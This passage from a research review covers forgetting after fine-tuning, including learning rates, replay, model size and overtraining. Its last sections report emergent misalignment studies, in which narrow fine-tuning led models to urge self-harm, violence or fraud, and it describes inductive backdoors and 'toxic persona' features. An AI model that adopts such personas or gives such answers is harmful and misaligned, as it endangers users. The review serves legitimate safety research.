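They also tested the idea by intervening, because a good predictor is not necessarily a cause. For the digit task, they calculated which correct labels would minimize the KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

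These experiments are good evidence that SFT need not cause more forgetting than RL if its examples are close to what the model would have written. They are weaker evidence that KL divergence directly causes the forgetting. Changing the labels also changes the errors that drive each training step, and large errors could cause both the KL divergence and the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a large shift on a new task disrupts old ones.

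The theorem and the best predictor also use different versions of KL divergence, so the proof does not directly explain why the predictor works. The theorem weights each answer by its new probability, while the predictor weights it by its old one. In the example with A, B and C, the predictor's version would be infinite for both models, because both give zero probability to an answer that used to have a probability of 0.3. In real models it stays finite, because no probability reaches exactly zero. The theorem's version predicted forgetting almost as well in the image network, explaining 93 per cent of the variation.

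### Damage from the learning rate

The settings researchers chose may also have made SFT look worse than it is. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities while keeping comparable gains on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated several comparisons from earlier studies, changing only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged for each step.

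The table gives the change, in percentage points, on the new task and on the average of the older tasks. The tool-use results are for Qwen2.5-7B and the others are for Llama 3.1 8B. All results are averages over three runs.

| New task | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Older tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | SFT | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| General knowledge | SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
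| General knowledge | RL | 0.000005 | 32 | +11.95 | −1.22 |
| Following instructions | SFT | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.56 | −25.92 |
| Following instructions | SFT | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| Following instructions | RL | 0.000005 | 32 | +21.39 | −1.97 |
| Tool use | SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | +26.11 | −10.71 |
| Tool use | SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | +25.08 | −1.43 |

On general knowledge, the gentler settings removed the loss and increased the gain. On tool use and following instructions, they removed most of the loss but reduced the gain by about one point and four points, respectively. A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the harmful settings for those two tasks.

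The gentler run on general knowledge took eight times as many steps at one-fifth the learning rate, so it could have moved the weights further in total, but it did almost no damage. Joshi and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved in their own runs, and saw no noticeable difference between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that the distance the weights move doesn't predict forgetting well. Training for too long doesn't explain the losses either, because the worst forgetting began early in the run.

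Once the learning rate is already low, lowering it further seems mostly to mean taking more steps to the same place, as the theory of small updates suggested, but this doesn't seem to hold at higher rates. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lowering the learning rate reduced the damage to English at first, but the benefit shrank until halving the rate doubled the number of steps and made no difference to the result.

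Joshi and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is not what allows a model to learn without forgetting. Their results do show that it is unnecessary in several cases where it had seemed important. The results do not refute the KL predictor, since a low learning rate may also keep the model close to the original. Joshi and colleagues also did not use mathematics as a new task, where Shenfeld and colleagues found the largest gap after trying dozens of settings.

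*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still reports large losses, with SFT lowering general abilities by 33.2 points on average. In one of its examples, accuracy on mathematics rose from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest trying a lower learning rate before attributing a loss of this size to SFT itself.

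Fine-tuning on even a small dataset can do some harm. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small collection of worked mathematics problems. Scores fell in all 14 subjects of a broad test, including slightly in mathematics. The drop was 11.97 per cent in engineering but only 0.12 per cent in business. Engineering, physics and chemistry fell most, as they did when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on the same problems. This overlap between two separately trained models would be unlikely if the damage were random.

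### Written answers suffer more than multiple-choice scores

The size of a loss also depends on the kind of test. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores on tasks that require a written answer, such as programming or following instructions, fell by about 20 to 49 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8 points.

The harsher of the two tool-use settings in the table shows the same split. Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions fell from 73 to 40 per cent, and its programming score from 64 to 47 per cent. Its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell only from 71.8 to 70.5 per cent, and its score on a test of what pronouns refer to rose by two points. The one clear exception was a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, where its score fell from 48 to 36 per cent.

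As with the heavily edited models, a model can score well on tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers, even if it can't write a usable answer itself. Harmon and colleagues asked for written reasoning and a final line in a fixed format even on multiple-choice questions, so their counts include these failures.

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of tests cover different abilities, and fine-tuning may harm programming more than factual knowledge. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats, which would help distinguish lost knowledge from trouble expressing it.

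### Suppressed and erased abilities

If a fine-tuned model fails a test, the ability may be gone from its weights, or the model may have stopped using it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated which of these happens, using small artificial models whose abilities they knew exactly. Some of these models had a program written directly into their weights.

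Jain and colleagues took a model that could count how often one letter, say a, appeared in a text, and fine-tuned it to count another, say b. In some of the fine-tuning examples, the number of b's was the number of a's plus a fixed amount, such as 3, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding 3. This shortcut fails on texts where the relation does not hold, and the model no longer reports the number of a's either. But it still has the ability to count a's, with a small addition on top that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

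In one set of experiments, removing a few weights or units from a fine-tuned model could be enough to bring the old behaviour back. A simple linear formula could also recover the original outputs from the fine-tuned model's activations. A model trained again on some of its original data regained the lost ability after only a few gradient steps. The experiments gave similar results for language models trained on simple children's stories.

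Quick recovery does not prove that an ability was fully intact, because a surviving part of it may have made relearning easier. A fair comparison needs a model that never had the ability. Recovery after removing the wrapper is better evidence, because it involves no new training on the old task. The experiments also used low learning rates and a new task for which the old ability was useful, both of which made the ability more likely to survive.

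In full-sized models, changing the prompt can provide a similar test because it leaves the weights unchanged. Harmon and colleagues tested models that had been further pre-trained on code. The models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when given an ordinary chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. The knowledge that returned with the better prompt cannot have been erased. Harmon and colleagues also cite *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), which argues that fine-tuning mainly changes the model's inference about which task it faces.

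So at least some measured forgetting is suppression, but perhaps not all of it. Where a loss remains under every prompt, the knowledge may have been erased, or it may still be there without anyone having found a way to reach it. Suppression is a weakness in safety training. Jain and colleagues warn that if such training only adds a wrapper, later fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could remove that wrapper.

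### Replaying earlier data

Replay protects older abilities by adding old data to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old data counts. Marek and colleagues tried two kinds of replay loss on that data: the ordinary text-prediction loss, and the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions, which penalises any change in the predictions.

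Developers who fine-tune a model often don't have its pre-training data, so Marek and colleagues also had the model generate substitute data. In a simple demonstration, they trained a 2-million-weight model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. With ordinary training, the model lost the ability to do each earlier task. When it first generated examples of the earlier tasks and then trained on them alongside the new one, it kept all of those abilities.

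They repeated the test with a model of 205 million weights, which they pre-trained on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, and self-generated text worked as well as real pre-training text. They also tried LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

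Replaying training data is harder for chat models, because they are usually trained to produce answers but not users' questions. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text that looked like pre-training data, including the start of a medical abstract, an essay about Cinderella and a piece of Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on the self-generated text almost completely prevented forgetting. Text from another model's pre-training collection worked equally well with the KL penalty, but training on it with ordinary text prediction caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary prediction forced the model to learn another new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only discouraged changes.

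Replay changes the direction of the update, and text that the model generates can serve as a rough list of the inputs to protect.

The replay results also show that a large shift in predictions on the new task is not enough to cause forgetting. A model that learns Spanish must change its predictions on Spanish text a great deal, with or without replay, but with replay it can keep its English. The KL predictor therefore probably works best when the training methods being compared have no information about the old tasks.

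Replay could not help when a model had almost no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pre-trained a very small model for an extremely long time, and it could then learn Spanish only by losing some of its English.

### What it costs to avoid the losses

A low learning rate, when it works, takes fewer resources than any other remedy, but researchers still have to test the model's older abilities, because Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign in the training loss or in the movement of the weights. This testing can take fairly few resources too. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each task and tested nine older abilities. Three of the tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A simple search that tried only four of the 21 combinations found the best one for chemistry and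 tool use.

Replay takes extra computation to process the old text, and the KL version also needs the original model's predictions. But replay allows a high learning rate. In Marek and colleagues' experiments with English and Spanish, models with replay reached the target loss much sooner than models that relied on a low learning rate to preserve their performance in English.

On some tasks, larger gains from fine-tuning still come with larger losses on older tasks. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam. The best overall settings for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gained 23.3 points on the exam questions and lost 9.9 on the older tasks. The mathematics score fell from 72 to 53 per cent. When they limited the loss to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3.

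Self-distillation, an on-policy method, did better on this task. The model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that can see the example answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. With the same limit of 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5. At its best overall settings it gained 26.7 and lost 5.4, and its mathematics score fell by only 2 points. But the score for following instructions fell by about 23 points with either method, and self-distillation needed about 1.9 times as much computation for training. Lin and colleagues also compared several remedies, including LoRA, averaging weights and weighting tokens differently in the loss. None completely removed the trade-off.

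Replay might reduce how much a model forgets when it is fine-tuned on tasks like the bar exam, but its best results so far come from models with about a billion weights or fewer. Marek and colleagues also measured forgetting in their chat model only with multiple-choice questions, which missed most of the damage in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

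## Comparisons across model size and length of pre-training

Most experiments so far used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, although companies deploy some that are far larger. Some measurements of finished models suggest that larger ones better tolerate random noise in their weights. In the Qwen2.5 family, for example, the region where such noise does no harm was nearly twice as wide at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion. But fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, and studies disagree about whether its side effects are milder, worse or about the same in larger models.

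### Conflicting results

The early study *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) identified larger models and more pre-training data as important protections against forgetting, according to *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2025).

Liu and Niehues tested how model size affects translation. They fine-tuned models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested directions that the fine-tuning had left out, such as German to Czech. A model can easily lose the ability to translate in these directions. If every German sentence in the training examples comes with an English translation, the model learns to associate German input with English output, and it has to override that association to write Czech.

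Liu and Niehues compared two sizes of M2M-124, a model built only for translation, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In both families, there was less forgetting in the larger model. Forgetting also increased with the amount of fine-tuning data, from little at 12,000 sentences per language pair to severe at 1.2 million. They conclude that small models fine-tuned on large datasets are the most vulnerable.

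Differences other than size had large effects too. On the full dataset of 54 million sentence pairs, M2M-124 with 0.6 billion weights lost much of its ability to translate into languages outside the fine-tuning data, while Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion lost only a little. M2M-124 takes a special code for the target language, whereas Qwen2.5 takes a written instruction. When Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with codes instead, its average quality score on such languages fell from 64.0 to 60.9, but with instructions it rose to 65.3. A second score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell either way, but less with instructions.

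Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite effect of size in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on instruction tasks one after another and tested knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Forgetting became more severe as size increased from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They suggest that the larger models' scores could fall further because they started higher. Shenfeld and colleagues cite this paper for the reverse claim, that forgetting diminishes with size.

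In their own experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found no such benefit. They repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy in chemistry came with a substantial loss of performance on other tasks.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with seven chat models of 4 to 80 billion weights fine-tuned on legal and medical data. It tracked 52 measures, many of which earlier studies had ignored, such as the length of answers and the accuracy of citations. It found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Smaller models lost more on some measures, including mathematics, citations and willingness to attempt vaguely specified tasks, but size made no clear difference to losses in reasoning, programming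 and robustness across languages.

Even the largest model in the study had side effects that common tests would miss. After legal training, Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion weights, scored 0.4 per cent higher on a broad test of knowledge and 0.7 per cent higher on following instructions, but its score for robustness across languages fell by 16.4 per cent.

The model family and the training method had clearer effects than size. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on legal data, a measure of how much the models wrote fell by 39 per cent for Gemma and 36 per cent for Llama, but only 3 per cent for Qwen. Thede and colleagues also compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Under matched conditions, the average loss was about 13 per cent with SFT and under 3 per cent with DPO.

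The table also includes two comparisons by Joshi and colleagues and one by Marek and colleagues.

| Study | Weights, in billions | What the models learned | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Niehues | 0.2 and 0.6; 0.5 and 7 | Translation | Lost less |
| Marek and colleagues | Mostly well under 1 | Spanish; mathematics | Lost less, if all models had the same loss before fine-tuning |
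| Luo and colleagues | 1 to 7 | A series of instruction tasks | Lost more |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3, 7 and 14 | Chemistry | Same trade-off at every size |
| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 | Law; medicine | No consistent relation |
| Joshi and colleagues | 1 and 8 | General knowledge; following instructions | Lost more or less, depending on the settings |
| Joshi and colleagues | 7 and 14 | Chemistry; tool use; the bar exam | Lost less, but also gained less |

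### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure forgetting. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on a four-option test, so a small model that scores 30 per cent can lose only 5 points before it falls to chance, while a model that scores 60 per cent can lose 35. If both forget everything, the better model loses seven times as many points.

Joshi and colleagues also compared harsh and gentle settings on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Comparing those results with the ones for 8 billion weights shows how much model size matters. The percentages below show how much of its original average score on older tasks each model lost.

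| New task | Settings | Loss at 1 billion weights | Loss at 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Harsh | 24.00 points (55%) | 33.00 points (59%) |
| General knowledge | Gentle | 2.72 points (6%) | None (gained 0.55 points) |
| Following instructions | Harsh | 20.77 points (45%) | 25.92 points (44%) |
| Following instructions | Gentle | 3.88 points (8%) | 1.60 points (3%) |

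With the harsh settings, the larger model lost more points than the smaller one but a similar share of its score. With the gentle settings, it lost less by both measures. Results from the same two models can therefore suggest that the larger model loses more, about the same, or less, depending on the settings and the measure. The settings were not fully matched, because the smaller model's learning rate was two to four times as high in these comparisons. With reinforcement learning, which used one learning rate for both sizes, the smaller model lost less on both tasks, though neither model lost as much as 2 points.

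Using one recipe for every size doesn't solve this problem, because the same learning rate may be high for one model and low for another. According to Joshi and colleagues, Luo and colleagues used a fixed recipe. Thede and colleagues also used one. Their results are useful to developers who apply the same settings to every model, but a different learning rate for each size could change the ranking. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by comparing the best trade-offs each size could achieve.

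Models of different sizes can also learn different amounts. Joshi and colleagues chose the best overall settings separately for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. After supervised fine-tuning on bar exam questions, the 7B model gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 on older tasks, while the 14B model gained 19.9 and lost 5.3. After fine-tuning on tool use, the 7B model gained 28.5 points and lost 2.8, while the 14B model gained 7.6 and lost 1.6. The 14B model had less to learn about tool use because it started with 62 per cent correct, compared with 41 per cent for the 7B model. For each point gained, the 14B model lost less than the 7B model on the bar exam but about twice as much on tool use.

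Results for individual abilities vary even more. The next table shows how the bar exam training changed four of them, in percentage points.

| Ability | Change at 7 billion weights | Change at 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −22.9 | −2.2 |
| Programming | −14.7 | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | −19.4 | −19.6 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) | −10.9 | −17.7 |

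The larger model appeared much safer to fine-tune when tested only on programming, but less safe when tested only on jailbreaks. However, it started with a better jailbreak score than the smaller model, and both models lost about half of their starting scores.

The choice of model families can also distort a comparison. In *CapTrack*, the Gemma and Llama models generally changed more than the Qwen models, and the largest Gemma model had only 12 billion weights. An average over all families could make small and medium models look more fragile than large ones because it includes Gemma only at those sizes.

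Finally, models of different sizes often differ in how many tokens of pre-training they received per weight. If a developer trains models with 8 and 70 billion weights on the same 15 trillion tokens, the smaller one is trained on 1,875 tokens per weight and the larger one on 214. An apparent effect of size could really be an effect of this difference in pre-training.

### Longer pre-training and fragile models

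Pre-training makes the best use of computing power at about 20 tokens per weight, according to a well-known estimate. Developers now use far more, because longer pre-training keeps improving a model and a small model is cheaper to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 90 times the estimated best number per weight.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. (The 2026 paper on curvature, whose first author is also called Springer, is a separate work.) The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with longer pre-training. After fine-tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent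 worse at following instructions than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. It performed at the level of a copy with half as much pre-training.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the drop was only 2 or 3 per cent. The term means that beyond a certain point, more pre-training makes a model worse after some later modification, even though the unmodified model is better. In OLMo-1B that point came at about 2.5 trillion tokens. The effect also depended on the task. When the copies were fine-tuned to work with images, longer pre-training kept improving the results on images, and only some of the older abilities suffered.

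The OLMo-1B comparison has two weaknesses. Springer and colleagues chose each copy's fine-tuning learning rate solely by performance on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues later showed that this can select needlessly harmful settings. The copies also came from a single pre-training run with a changing learning rate, so they differed in more than the number of tokens they were trained on.

To remove the second problem, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights and measured perplexity on ordinary web text. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pre-training, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. On the curvature account, this means that the loss around the final weights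 was steeper on average in those models.

Overtraining occurs when this sensitivity grows faster than the model improves. Suppose three lengths of pre-training give perplexities of 30, 27 and 26, and the same noise raises them by 1, 2 and 4. The perplexities after the noise are 31, 29 and 30, so the middle length is best. With more noise, the turning point would come earlier in pre-training, as it did in the experiments.

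Fine-tuning on mathematics, programming or question answering produced the same pattern when the learning rate stayed fixed. With higher learning rates, models reached the turning point after less pre-training. A lower learning rate can postpone the problem, but Springer and colleagues note that it can also limit how much the model learns.

### A proof for linear models

Springer and colleagues also prove that catastrophic overtraining is inevitable in a simplified linear model. The cause is incremental feature learning, in which the model learns patterns in the data one after another.

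A small example shows how this can make a model fragile. Suppose the model represents each pattern by two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product should equal the pattern's strength, $s$. The loss is $\tfrac12(ab-s)^2$. The model learns strong patterns before weak ones. Before it learns a pattern, both weights are close to zero and the loss is about $\tfrac12 s^2$. Afterwards, both weights are $\sqrt{s}$ and the loss is zero.

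Now add independent random noise with variance $v$ to each weight. While both weights are near zero, the noise hardly matters, because each error multiplies something tiny. Once both weights are $\sqrt{s}$, the same noise costs an extra $sv$ on average. Learning the pattern therefore helps the noisy model only if

$$\tfrac12 s^2 > sv, \quad\text{or}\quad s > 2v$$

If $v = 0.09$, learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 and adds only 0.09 of noise damage. Learning a pattern of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.005 but adds 0.009 of noise damage, so it does more harm than good. The undisturbed model's loss doesn't show this harm, because it still falls with every pattern the model learns.

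Springer and colleagues show that restraining the model during fine-tuning can delay overtraining in their linear setting, but this worsens performance on the new task. Their proof does not establish when a real language model would reach the turning point. They saw no overtraining in OLMo-7B when it was pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B had received about 2,500 at its turning point. If the turning point depends on this ratio, the larger model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, but nobody has shown that it scales this way.

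### Spare capacity

Marek and colleagues offer a different explanation for the effects of long pre-training. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could hold at most about 3 megabytes. Once pre-training has nearly filled this capacity, the model has to overwrite old information to learn anything new.

In tests that fine-tuned English models on Spanish, models with 6 million weights forgot more English the longer they had been pre-trained. Replay could not help the model pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, but a copy pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish under a KL penalty without getting worse at English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily pre-trained models failed to reach the target in Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

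Marek and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to the same loss before fine-tuning them, and the larger ones forgot less. Matching the loss removes the objection that larger models have more to lose, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They found that larger models with less pre-training are easier to fine-tune than smaller models with more.

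They found the same relation when they fine-tuned on mathematics. There they expressed forgetting as lost pre-training, so a model at 90 per cent predicted its original kind of text only as well as if it had been pre-trained on 10 per cent fewer tokens. Replay with a KL penalty reduced forgetting much more than larger model size did.

A lack of spare capacity cannot explain all of progressive sensitivity, because random noise contains nothing to store but still did more damage after longer pre-training. Sensitivity alone does not explain the Spanish results, because the penalty could protect the old predictions only by stopping the model from learning. Long pre-training may cause both problems. Replay should help more with sensitivity than with a lack of capacity.

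How well a model withstands fine-tuning depends on the pre-training recipe as well as the length of pre-training. Marek and colleagues pre-trained models with 6 million weights to the same loss at different learning rates, and the models trained at higher rates forgot less when they later learned Spanish. As with OLMo-1B, a model that looks as good as another before fine-tuning, or even better, can withstand it less well.

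### The gap between tested and deployed models

The largest models in these comparisons are Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion weights, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. *CapTrack* trained both with the same settings as the small models. Qwen3-Next is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so Llama 3.3 uses more computation per token. The studies that tried many learning rates at each size stopped at 14 billion weights, and the clearest evidence for overtraining comes from models with about 1 billion or fewer.

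These results don't establish how prone frontier systems are to side effects. There is no consistent trend between 4 and 80 billion weights that could be extrapolated to larger models. The overtraining results don't directly predict side effects at the frontier either, because a frontier model may have been trained on more or fewer tokens per weight than the models in these studies, and companies often publish neither the number of tokens nor the number of weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also describe the relation between KL divergence and forgetting at frontier scale as unknown.

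Frontier developers also train their models differently from most of these experiments, which apply one or two rounds of fine-tuning to a finished model. A company can combine many kinds of data and rewards and add replay. Replay and the learning rate had larger effects than size in several of the experiments, so differences in training recipe could outweigh differences in size. A company with its own checkpoints, or an outsider limited to open models, could measure the effect of size by fine-tuning several models from one family, choosing the learning rate separately for each and comparing how much each loses for the same gain.

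## Experiments in which narrow training changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model forget abilities, but it can also add behaviour that appears nowhere in the training examples. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write code may praise dictators. Researchers usually test for such side effects by asking the model open-ended questions and having another model grade the answers.

### Emergent misalignment

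Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the finding in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money and called for an end to humanity.

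How often the models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original study, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

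Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Training on secure code did not cause it. So the effect can't come from the insecure code alone, or from fine-tuning on code in general. The main difference between the two insecure-code datasets is what they imply about the assistant, which deceives the user in the original and helps a teacher in the control.

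Some of the control's effect could also come from weaker training. A model already gives insecure code a higher probability when the user has asked for it, so the errors that drive each training step are smaller.

The control also failed in a replication by Nadaf, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before training, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. The models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

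Nadaf did find the expected difference with a finer measurement, calculating how far the first training step would shift probability from a prepared aligned answer to a misaligned one. The shift was about 7 per cent larger for insecure code than for the educational version. But a step of the same length on ordinary chat data shifted probability in the same direction, and slightly further than insecure code did. What the examples imply seems to have a small effect at this scale.

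### Bad advice and newer models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They created 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. In every subject, training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

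Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the models are less likely to have just copied a malicious style from the examples. The researchers suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

Misalignment can appear even when only some of the training examples are bad. In datasets of 6,000 examples, it appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure.

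The effect is much less reliable in open models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight of them on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their measure compares the rate of bad behaviour before training, $r$, with the rate after it, $r'$:

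$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100 per cent. The table shows the average shift over all datasets, and the percentage-point changes in ordinary test scores and in the share of answers that made sense.

| Model | Average shift | Ordinary test scores | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
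| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |

The amount of change has no clear relation to model size. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but this may not mean that newer models are safer. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, and their version of it left an important part of most layers in Qwen3.8-27B untouched because of the model's unusual design. The result for Ministral-3-14B is also doubtful, because some of its bad answers could reflect lost ability. They did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

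Training on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average score of 0.00 on the original eight questions. But it had effects that those questions did not detect, including a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, said in a 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that researchers don't understand well how emergent misalignment varies with how capable a model is. He said larger models do not seem to avoid it, and they can do more harm when it occurs because they are better at carrying out deceptive plans.

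### Harmless facts

Narrow training can change broad behaviour even when the training examples are harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete names from a 19th-century book by John James Audubon. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in conversations unrelated to birds. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the effect was much weaker in open models.

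In another experiment, which Evans described to Qureshi, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as his favourite music. No single fact identified him, and none was about politics. The model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, named his mother correctly and talked about expanding Germany's territory. A similar method worked with American presidents, including early ones who appear far less often in pre-training text.

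These results are hard to describe as damage, because a model has to combine the facts with a lot of other knowledge to work out whom they describe. The results also mean that a developer can't rule out such side effects by checking training examples one at a time.

### Features for a persona

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, 2.1 million in this case, of which only a few are active at once. They found 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad answers, then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.

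The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other features in the top ten involved sarcasm. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some o3-mini models.

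In their explanation, a model learns many kinds of character during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because that lowers the loss. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to do so too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and role-play became more active, and features for refusal and empathy became less active. However, most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to safety.

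If this explanation is right, the persona should exist before fine-tuning, and blocking it should prevent the effect. Nadaf tested both predictions. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in the activations came from it. The differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf combined them into a few persona directions.

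Removing these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the training examples, so it had no bad behaviour to generalize from. Nadaf's reverse test avoids this problem by adding the directions to the original model without fine-tuning, which raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

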